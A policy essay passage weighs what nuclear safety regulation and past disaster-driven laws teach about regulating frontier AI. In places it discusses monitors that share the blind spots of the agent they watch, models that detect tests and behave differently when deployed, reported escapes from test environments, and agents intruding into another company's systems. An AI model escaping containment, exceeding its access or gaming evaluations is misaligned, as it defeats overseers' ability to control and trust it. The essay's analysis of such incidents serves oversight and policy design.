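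Australia faces the same shortage. The government's plan needs people to carry it out, and Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" A government could hire and train such people before its legislature agrees on a law.

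## Does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

The history of nuclear power is a useful guide to how companies should handle a dangerous technology. It is much weaker evidence that people are too afraid of AI, because reactors built up a record that limits how dangerous we can reasonably think they are, and frontier AI has no such record. In debates about AI, some people cite the nuclear industry as a model of caution, while others cite nuclear power as a promising technology that fear nearly destroyed.

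### Running AI companies like nuclear plants

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI before he quit in the autumn of 2026. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that the stakes of its failures grow as AI becomes more capable (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). He thinks losing control of AI could do more harm than a reactor disaster (Walla, *עובד OpenAI לשעבר*, 2026). For frontier releases, he proposes "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*,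 2026).

Redundancy means that no single failure is enough to cause an accident. If a plant has three safeguards that each fail once in 100 times, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000.

If three safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables all three at once, that chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 times higher. At a Browns Ferry reactor, a fire started by a candle disabled all the emergency cooling. At Fukushima, one earthquake cut off the main power supply and caused the tsunami that disabled the backup generators.

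AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots. Unlike a stuck valve, a capable agent might also find a way around each safeguard in turn. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson himself warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once people are using them. His proposal is sound, but AI companies would need safeguards that fail for different reasons, and they have much less practice at designing them than nuclear engineers do.

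In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj thinks AI companies should learn from how the nuclear industry policed itself. He describes the companies as hostages of one another, since one company's recklessness pressures the others to follow and a disaster at one could ruin them all. Utility executives reached the same conclusion about their own companies in 1979 and set up INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body.

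However, most American utilities at that time were regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they learned. AI companies compete for the same customers and may not want rivals inspecting their work. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which had the legal power to close a plant. If AI companies copied INPO without a regulator with that kind of power, a company that disliked its rating could ignore it.

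### Too little safety or too much regulation?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) that one large accident could destroy public trust in AI, and also that "speculative fears" could lead to rules that cripple American innovation. The paper cites an analysis that associates the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. It adds that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

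These two worries are compatible. If an accident would make the public reject a useful technology, the lost benefits are part of the accident's harm, and even a company that cares only about growth should spend money to prevent one. But the 72 percent figure probably overstates the effect of fear, since American utilities were already canceling reactors before Three Mile Island.

The nuclear industry's treatment of the public may have mattered too. An essay recommended by the technology writer John Gruber (2026) argues that nobody trusted nuclear companies when the accidents came because the companies had spent two decades talking over people's heads. The nuclear pioneer Alvin Weinberg admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question that we missed rather badly". AI companies also have little public trust as they face accidents of their own.

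### Are existing laws enough?

Michael Lind argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with some changes, can handle the threats from AI. He thinks there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, defense and other fields. On this view, a medical regulator should deal with medical AI, and there is no need for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

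Regulating AI by the field in which it is used works well for a faulty diagnosis. It works less well for a model that escapes from its developer's test environment, because at that point nobody is using it in any particular field. The same model may also be used in hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and each field's regulator would have to discover the same flaw separately.

The political writer Matt Stoller also prefers existing law, for a different reason. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (nuclear-news, September 2026), he accepts that AI may be dangerous, perhaps to human existence, but thinks talk of doom helps the companies choose how the government treats them. He would apply ordinary law on negligence and fraud to the people in charge. The pressure to act at once reminds him of the months before the Iraq war and of the 2008 financial crisis.

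Stoller was right that the companies would try to write their own rules. Later that month, AI executives left a White House meeting with promises of self-regulation. But talk of doom doesn't explain that outcome very well, because President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and opposed regulation. A warning may also be true even if it benefits the company that gives it.

Both Lind and Stoller rely on laws that mostly punish harm after it happens. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Nuclear power raised the same problem, and governments responded with special liability laws that made operators responsible, capped what they owed, and required insurance or provided a public guarantee. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the closest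 parallel to frontier AI for this reason. A cap makes insurance possible, but it also means the operator never pays the full cost of the worst accident, so liability cannot replace inspection.

### Reactors or bombs?

Many objections to the comparison concern nuclear weapons specifically. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Among other analogies, she criticizes the idea of AI as a new Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar program to race for advanced AI, but Gibbons thinks the United States needs time to deal with the dangers. She does find the analogy helpful in one respect, because it shows that a few people can make decisions that endanger millions.

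Little of this affects Robinson's proposal, because nobody runs a nuclear power plant to win a race. But Gibbons also quotes two experts who found "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful AI model in nuclear weapons, and nuclear power has none either.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the skepticism concerns international control, where software is much harder to monitor than uranium. There is more optimism in the works on domestic safety rules, which borrow from the regulation of power plants and aircraft. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

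### A record that limits the danger

When something has not happened in n trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. For a meltdown at an American reactor, the record since Three Mile Island puts that limit at about 1 in 1,500 a year. If we count five frontier AI companies over four years, we have 20 company-years without a catastrophe, and the same rule gives

3/20 = 15 percent a year for each company.

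Almost every opinion about AI is consistent with that limit. Even this calculation assumes that the models of 2026 are no more dangerous than those of 2023, which few people believe. Reactor accidents also showed roughly how much damage a meltdown does, but there has been no AI catastrophe to measure.

Smaller failures offer some evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to the internet, the first such case to become public, according to CNAS. An engineer who studies a stuck valve in a reactor can list everything else that would have to go wrong before the core melts, and estimate how likely each step is. No one has a comparable list for how an escaped AI agent could cause a catastrophe. Such incidents therefore show that safeguards fail, but not how close they came to disaster.

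For the same reason, regulators can't simply copy nuclear safety targets. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the nuclear industry's method, in which engineers estimate the probability of an accident and keep it below a limit, among the techniques that AI developers could borrow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the Dutch limit as an example. The yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people must not exceed

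1/100,000 ÷ N².

The limit on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000, and for one that kills 1,000 people it is 1 in a billion. For 50 deaths, the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53, the limit is 1 in 2.5 million. To show from their record alone that they meet that limit, AI companies would need about 7.5 million company-years without such an accident. For human extinction the limit would be about 1 in 60 billion trillion, which no company could show it had met and regulators could not check.

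### Dose and computing power

A badge can record a nuclear worker's radiation dose, and a given dose carries about the same risk at one plant as at another. Scientists disagree about the risk of very small doses, but they agree on what they are measuring. AI laws instead measure the computing used to train a model. Companies can count that precisely, but its relation to harm keeps changing.

Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would then take

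10²⁶ / 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations in 2029.

A law that still applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would miss a model trained with less that was as dangerous as those the law was written to cover. It might also burden a large model that is harmless.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) concedes that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for risk but defends them as perhaps the only workable ones until governments can evaluate models well. It also points out that a poor proxy does little harm if it only triggers a duty to register. A rule that forbids certain uses of a model needs much better evidence. Testing what a model can do would measure risk more directly, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas measuring a reactor's radiation does not change the dose.

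### Fixed plants and copyable software

A dangerous reactor stays where it is, and a regulator can close it. A developer can also switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no regulator can recall them. Mistakes in releasing weights are therefore harder to correct than almost any mistake at a power plant.

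Before release, a frontier model is more like a reactor. Training it takes a large data center of specialized chips, which few companies make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first be required to notify the government of large training runs. As models became more dangerous, companies would also have to assess the risks in advance, much as a nuclear operator must present a "safety case", a documented argument that a plant is safe. Some runs might eventually need regulators' approval before they began.

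Software also avoids one of the main causes of the rise in nuclear costs. A new rule could force a builder to cut through finished steel and concrete, but a developer can often change a model without rebuilding the data center. Repeating a long training run would still be very expensive, so it helps to settle the rules before the run starts.

Domestic regulation also protects a country less from AI than from nuclear accidents. A meltdown does most of its damage nearby, so American rules protect Americans from most reactor accidents that could hurt them. An AI model trained abroad could cause a catastrophe in the United States no matter how strict American law was.

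### Speed and political strength

Reactors took about a decade to build, so regulators had time to learn from one plant before the next ones opened, though they often failed to. AI models can become obsolete in less time than a legislature takes to pass a bill, and international agreement is slower still. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that countries needed more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the first international nuclear authority, and that they chose the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. Detailed rules about how to build a model would soon be out of date. A duty to show that each new model is safe enough would last longer, but the regulator would have to judge the argument.

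Nuclear power was also easier for its opponents to stop than AI is. They could challenge every plant at a hearing or in court, and local officials could block one by refusing to plan for an evacuation. An AI model needs no license in the United States and has no site where local residents could object, so its opponents can usually block only data centers.

AI companies are richer than the utilities were, and in 2026 they had the support of a president. This makes excessive regulation less likely than it was for nuclear power in the 1970s. But the nuclear industry also had government support in the 1950s, and the AI companies' position could weaken quickly after a serious accident.

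### Who is reassuring whom?

Risk experts in the 1970s rated nuclear power much less dangerous than the public did, and most people in the industry agreed with the experts, so nuclear power became the standard example of exaggerated fear. With AI, several people who build the technology are more alarmed than the public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 percent, according to nuclear-news. Other experts think the danger is tiny, so the public could be too frightened or not frightened enough.

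Stoller's suspicion of the companies' motives is a reason to discount such warnings somewhat, though the suspicion applies better to chief executives than to employees like Robinson who give up their jobs. The nuclear experts had motives too, and they turned out to be too confident in the Reactor Safety Study.

### When would strict rules pay?

Since nobody knows p, the chance of a catastrophe, it helps to see how much it matters. Suppose strict rules would remove a fifth of the risk from American companies, and those companies account for half of the total risk. The fraction of all the risk that the rules remove is then

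r = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The rules cost $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of American economic output. Lighter rules would remove only 1 percent of the risk and cost $1 billion. The catastrophe is human extinction, but an American legislature counts only the 340 million people in its own country, valued at $10 million each, so L is $3.4 quadrillion. The table gives the yearly benefit of each set of rules minus its cost.

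| Chance of extinction per year | Expected yearly loss | Strict rules | Light rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | +$3,300 billion | +$339 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | +$240 billion | +$33 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | −$66 billion | +$2.4 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | −$97 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | −$100 billion | −$1 billion |

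Strict rules break even at an annual risk of about 1 in 3,400, and light ones at 1 in 34,000. Hubinger estimates the risk at roughly 1 in 100 a year. If we spread the 2022 tournament's forecasts evenly over the years to 2100, the AI specialists' 3 percent becomes 1 in 2,600 a year and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent becomes 1 in 20,000. Hubinger and the typical specialist should support the strict rules, while the typical superforecaster should support only the light ones. If the legislature counted all 8 billion people, the strict rules would break even at 1 in 80,000, and even the superforecasters should support them.

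Much smaller disasters would not justify such rules. If a catastrophe meant $1 billion of damage, strict rules that cost $100 billion a year would be wasteful even if they prevented one every month. The case for strict rules depends entirely on the worst outcomes, which are the ones we know least about.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI with the Covid pandemic, which Lind treats as an example of panic. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Jones notes that many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5 percent of output every year, "depending on the effectiveness"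 of the spending, as Jones puts it.

Jones gave no weight to future generations in most of these calculations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for people thousands of years from now. Governments can therefore take extinction seriously without accepting a controversial moral theory.

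### A justified fear and a useless rule

All the positive numbers in the table depend on r, because greater danger makes the strict rules more valuable only if they reduce it. If they removed none of the risk, they would lose $100 billion a year even in the top row, where the chance of extinction is 1 in 100.

The value of spending to prevent extinction depends on how much it reduces the risk, which is easy to overlook when the sums are so large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that even on risk estimates as low as those of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, a society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid extinction. But the calculation compares a future with the risk to one without it, so it assumes that the spending removes all the danger. If the spending removed only a hundredth of the danger, it would be worth far less.

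A test that an AI model can detect may have an r close to zero, however often companies repeat it. A rule can even increase risk. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety does this, because competitors feel safe enough to release immature systems sooner. If passing an official test persuaded a company to skip its own precautions, r would be negative.

### What would ALARA mean for AI?

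ALARA would require AI companies to reduce risk as far as they reasonably can, even below any legal limit. British regulators use a similar principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", and the *International AI Safety Report* lists it among the tools from other industries. The NRC's price per person-rem told nuclear companies when they could stop, and the same reasoning gives a price for extinction risk. If L is $3.4 quadrillion, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth

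$3.4 quadrillion / 1,000,000 = $3.4 billion.

Another month of testing that cost a company $500 million would be worth doing if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 6.8 million, but no experiment could detect a difference that small. An inspector could therefore always ask for another month, and the company could always answer that it would make no difference. Nuclear companies struggled to find a reasonable stopping point even though they could measure the radiation dose they avoided, so an AI rule in the same form would probably be worse.

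Regulators could instead tie specific duties to what a model can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, might need tighter security and outside testing before release. The NRC's 2026 proposal would similarly replace ALARA with duties that apply at set doses. AI companies would know when they had done enough, though the regulator would have to revise the rules as models changed.

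### Does delay cost lives?

According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because it would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. Germany's reactor closures suggest that he could be right. The people who die because a medical discovery comes late are as hard to identify as those who died from coal smoke.

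Suppose better AI would save 100,000 American lives a year, and a rule delays it by six months. The delay costs 50,000 lives. It saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance that all 340 million Americans die by more than

50,000 / 340,000,000 = about 1 in 6,800.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent should support the delay if it would remove at least about 1/340 of the danger, while someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 should oppose the delay even if it would remove the danger completely.

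Germany burned coal when it closed its reactors, but a country that delays a new AI model can keep using the old one, so it loses only the improvement, and only temporarily. An extension of another model by Jones, from *‘The AI Dilemma’*, shows that the option of a pause weakens the case for accepting a high risk in return for growth. A society may accept considerable danger if the only alternative is never having AI, but if it can have safer AI a little later, the only benefits it gains by hurrying are those it would lose during the wait. The pause is useful only if someone makes AI safer in that time. Otherwise, a six-month pause would lead to the same 50,000 deaths without saving any lives.

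Sunstein, who criticizes excessive precaution elsewhere, accepts that when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can work out its probability, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". He still wants regulators to choose the least expensive way to get it. That preference supports a short delay for a particular test more than an indefinite delay.

### Which nuclear lessons survive?

The most useful lesson from nuclear power is to act on small failures. Engineers knew about the faulty valve at Davis-Besse 18 months before the same fault led to a meltdown at Three Mile Island. Regulators don't need to know the probability of extinction to require companies to report and study escaped AI agents. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report, since a company that decides afterward has a reason to call an incident unimportant.

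Regulators should also prepare for more than one kind of accident. The NRC concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe and neglected slow leaks. An AI regulator that checked models only when companies released them to the public would miss accidents during training and testing, which is when some of the incidents that alarmed Robinson occurred.

The lesson about cost still applies to AI, though less strongly. Changing the rules for a half-finished model is cheaper than changing them for a half-finished reactor, but a company still needs to know before a training run what it will have to prove afterward.

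Nuclear safety targets don't carry over to AI, and neither does the familiar conclusion that the public was too afraid of nuclear power. That conclusion rested on decades of reactor operation and measurable radiation doses, so showing that people are too afraid of AI would require evidence about AI.

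## What makes public alarm produce well-aimed rules?

Public alarm has led to some American rules that worked well and others that cost far more than they were worth. A scandal over birth defects led to a new drug law in 1962, and a gas leak in India led to public reporting of toxic pollution. The attacks of September 11, 2001, led to both cheap and expensive measures against hijacking. Three cases can't show how often alarm produces good rules, but they differ enough to suggest what makes a rule well aimed.

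### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that doctors in Europe also prescribed for morning sickness, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* (2024). But while Richardson-Merrell's application to sell it was pending, the company gave doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for trials on about 20,000 patients. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that at least 207 of the patients were pregnant and that 17 of these women later reported deformed infants.

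Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill grew out of concern about prices, before the alarm over thalidomide. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes how medicine costs were straining American households even before Kefauver held hearings on them. Congress had seemed ready to block reform, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*. In July 1962 Kefauver told the press about thalidomide to revive the bill, and Congress passed it unanimously that year.

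The law is best known for requiring companies to prove that a drug works before they sell it. That rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Other parts of the law addressed the scandal more directly. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug, whereas before they could start if the agency did not object in time. The FDA also gained more control over trials, and companies had to tell it about adverse reactions.

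The law also made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective, which is direct evidence that the law addressed a real problem. The law's drawbacks are harder to measure. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. But fewer new drugs were appearing in some other countries too, so the law may not have caused the whole decline.

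### Toxic releases after Bhopal

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people and injured more than 100,000, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution*. Americans feared a similar accident at home, and in 1986 Congress passed a law to prepare communities for chemical emergencies.

At the last minute, a few senators added a requirement that had little to do with such accidents. Manufacturers would have to report each year how much of each listed chemical every factory released, including routine, legal releases. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, write that neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in the idea, because publishing numbers seemed weak compared with setting limits.

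In their first reports, companies disclosed that they had released 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in a year. Representative Henry Waxman had estimated 80 million pounds a year in 1985, and companies had denounced even that figure as paranoid. Over the 11 years after the first reports, reported releases to air, water and land fell by 46 percent.

Disclosure did not cause all of that decline. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that nobody tracked these releases before 1987 and that factories that did not have to report provide no data for comparison. Graham and Miller also cite an analysis of the waste that factories reported between 1991 and 1994, which attributed half of the reported reductions to changes in how companies counted.

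*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found that much of the drop in oil refineries' toxic releases was a by-product of ordinary limits on other air pollutants. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that disclosure probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments information they could act on.

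Companies also reported their releases in pounds, regardless of how harmful each chemical was. If a factory replaced 100,000 pounds of a mild chemical with 10,000 pounds of one that was 50 times as harmful, its reported releases would fall by 90 percent while the harm rose fivefold. Companies as a whole do not seem to have made such switches, at least with cancer-causing chemicals. Releases of these chemicals fell by 16 percent from 1995 to 1999, compared with 7 percent for all listed chemicals.

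### Cockpit doors, air marshals and baggage

After September 11, Americans feared that terrorists would again hijack airliners and crash them into buildings. The government required stronger cockpit doors on more than 6,000 planes and put thousands of armed air marshals on flights. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the two measures with a simple formula:

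cost per life saved = yearly cost / (yearly deaths without the measure × share of the risk removed)

They assumed that without new security, an attack as deadly as September 11 would happen every ten years, killing about 300 people a year on average. They also assumed that intelligence, airport screening and other checks before boarding would remove half the risk, and they divided the other half equally among the doors, the marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back. Since marshals would be on only about one threatened flight in ten, they cut the marshals' share to a tenth of that.

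| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of the risk removed | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |
| The same, if attacks came once in 100 years | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

American regulators usually accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved, so the doors are worth their cost but the marshals are not. The shares of risk reduction credited to each measure are guesses, but the result does not depend much on them. The doors would be worth their cost even if they removed only 1.3 percent of the risk, and the marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if no other measure worked.

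The calculation leaves out economic damage, and including it would strengthen the case for both measures. But even if each attack also did $100 billion of damage, the marshals would prevent about $170 million of damage and five deaths a year, which together are still worth far less than the $900 million the marshals cost.

Congress also required airports to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002, up from about 5 percent before the attacks. This rule addressed a different threat, since the hijackers had not put bombs in their luggage. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) estimated how screening affected passenger numbers by comparing airports that introduced it at different times. Screening was associated with a drop of about 6 percent in passengers starting trips at an airport. It probably caused the drop, because it had no effect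 on the number of passengers who only changed planes there, whose bags were not screened again.

Some of the people who stopped flying drove instead, which is more dangerous. The researchers estimated that Americans took 3.2 million fewer air trips in the last quarter of 2002, with 2.7 flights per trip. In earlier work they had found 15 more road deaths for every million fewer boardings. That gives

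3.2 × 2.7 × 15 = about 130 deaths.

This figure is much less certain than the 6 percent. The ratio of 15 deaths comes from the months after the attacks, when people were avoiding planes out of fear. People who merely disliked waiting with their luggage may have been more likely to stay home instead of driving. Fear itself probably caused more deaths than the rule did. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimate that travelers' whole response to the attacks caused 327 road deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all.

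### Was a proposal ready?

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why some ideas become law after a crisis. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it as three separate streams of activity: people notice problems, specialists work out policies, and the political mood changes. A *policy window* is a short period when someone can join all three. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close unused because attention moves to another problem before there is time to design a solution from scratch.

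The drug law fits this account well, since Kefauver had been campaigning for years when the scandal broke. The drafters of the toxic release law also saved time by combining lists of chemicals that New Jersey and Maryland had already drawn up. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that the strongest proposals are technically sound and easy to carry out, and requiring a yearly form is easier than setting hundreds of new pollution limits.

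But preparation does more to explain why a law passes than whether it is well aimed, because a ready proposal can pass whether or not it is good. The EPA was drafting the Superfund law before Love Canal became famous, and that law cost billions of dollars for benefits that critics consider small. The government already had a few air marshals before September 2001, which made it easy to hire thousands more.

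Preparing rules in advance can even direct a law away from the danger that frightened people. Requiring proof that drugs work would not have prevented the thalidomide births, and requiring reports of routine pollution would not have prevented Bhopal. Both rules were useful, but protection against a second Bhopal had to come from the law's separate emergency planning provisions. By contrast, no complete plan was ready when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the best remedies came from the people who investigated its causes.

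### Did anyone know the cause?

An expert body that investigates accidents can supply a remedy when nobody has prepared one. In 1990, Congress authorized the Chemical Safety Board to investigate chemical accidents, but the board did not begin work until 1998, 14 years after the Bhopal disaster. It recommends changes and does not issue fines. The chemical companies' trade association calls its reports "a valuable resource" and has lobbied to keep the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

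Cockpit doors are an exception. The Federal Aviation Administration set a standard for them in January 2002, two and a half years before the national commission on the September 11 attacks published its report. The government could act before the report because everyone already knew that the hijackers had entered the cockpits.

The cause of the TWA Flight 800 crash in 1996 was less obvious. The National Transportation Safety Board was already investigating, but a White House commission proposed measures against terrorism without waiting for the result. In 2000 the board concluded that fuel vapor in a tank had probably exploded, which passenger screening could not have prevented. An investigation can't make rules well aimed if politicians act before it ends and never revisit what they did.

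### Could anyone measure success and change the rule?

Measuring toxic releases in pounds gave companies and officials a number to reduce. But companies can move harm to places where nobody counts it. The Niskanen Center describes research that found firms cut greenhouse gas emissions at plants that had to report them, while emission rates rose by 25 to 60 percent at their plants below the reporting cutoff.

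Cockpit doors had no such number, because hijackings are too rare for a fall in deaths to be good evidence that the doors work. But engineers can test whether a door withstands a person's weight or a bullet. For rare disasters, a test of the safeguard is often the best target available, provided that the safeguard would stop the disaster. The number of flights with an air marshal is just as easy to count but is a poor measure of safety. Marshals had made 59 arrests by the time of Stewart and Mueller's analysis, none related to terrorism.

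Being able to revise the rules also helped. The EPA could add chemicals or industries to the toxic release list and change the reporting thresholds without a new law. It added almost 300 chemicals in 1995, and mines and power plants began reporting with their 1998 releases. By 1999 metal mines, which the original law had not covered, accounted for about half of all reported releases.

Nobody built a comparable review into the air marshal program. The Cato Institute argues that officials are too afraid of the public's reaction to relax security measures that cost more than they are worth. Regular review might help, but it can also threaten a useful institution. Under President Trump, the White House has asked Congress to end funding for the Chemical Safety Board in five budget requests since 2017. Congress refused each time and approved $14 million for the board in January 2026, according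 to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). The Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* shows that the president again proposed closing the board.

### Who investigates AI incidents?

AI policy meets the first of these conditions fairly well, since legislators can already draw on several detailed bills and state laws. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely".

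The biggest gap is in investigation. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials considered the breach too minor for the state's mandatory reporting rule. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned of this and similar incidents from companies, outside researchers and government testers who chose to disclose them.

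*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports no widely used system for recording AI near misses, although other dangerous industries collect them routinely. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. Under a similar rule, an operator at the Davis-Besse reactor would not have had to report the stuck valve in 1977, because nobody was hurt. Automatic monitoring isn't enough on its own. In one analysis of AI cloud services that the paper cites, people rather than monitors reported 38 percent of incidents.

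Investigators also need evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep logs of what an agent did, system documentation, and information about the tools it used. How long developers keep these records also matters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August, an incident the company disclosed in October. If a company deleted its logs after 30 days, nobody could reconstruct a case like that.

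Aviation offers an institutional model. Airlines fly the planes, one agency regulates them, and a separate one investigates crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them. It also recommends keeping reports apart from legal liability, so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes. Victims could still sue for damages, as they can after plane crashes. American courts do not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in those lawsuits, but victims can prove their case in other ways.

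The United States has moved partway toward independent investigation of AI incidents. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Michael is not an independent investigator, because his department uses AI. In September, experts had called for a new federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposed a temporary commission like the one that followed September 11. In November members of both parties backed a bill to create a permanent review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

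A permanent board would probably be more useful than a commission that thoroughly explains one disaster, because a board can notice when the same fault has caused several small incidents at different companies.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Since the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, it matters who can change the thresholds in AI laws. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law, much as the EPA could change the list of chemicals. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them. Companies could also keep a model just below the threshold, as the owners of small power plants did with their plants.

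A *safety case* comes closer to measuring danger itself. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company has to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

Suppose a developer wants to let an AI agent work on its own software. The main claim is that the agent can't do serious damage unnoticed. One supporting claim is that a monitor catches attempts at sabotage. As evidence, testers try 300 times to get harmful code past the monitor, and it catches every attempt. The chance of a miss is then probably below

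3 / 300 = 1 percent.

That number is useful only if the agent's attempts would resemble the testers'. An agent that made 1,000 similar attempts a year might still succeed up to ten times, so the case would also need a reason why a single success would not be a disaster. The exercise is useful because it exposes these assumptions, and an incident that contradicts one of them should prompt a review of the case.

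Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the plane was safe. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily do the same. Regulators would need enough skilled staff to spot a weak argument, and the confidence to reject it even when the company says this will delay the release by a month.

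### Can companies weaken flexible rules?

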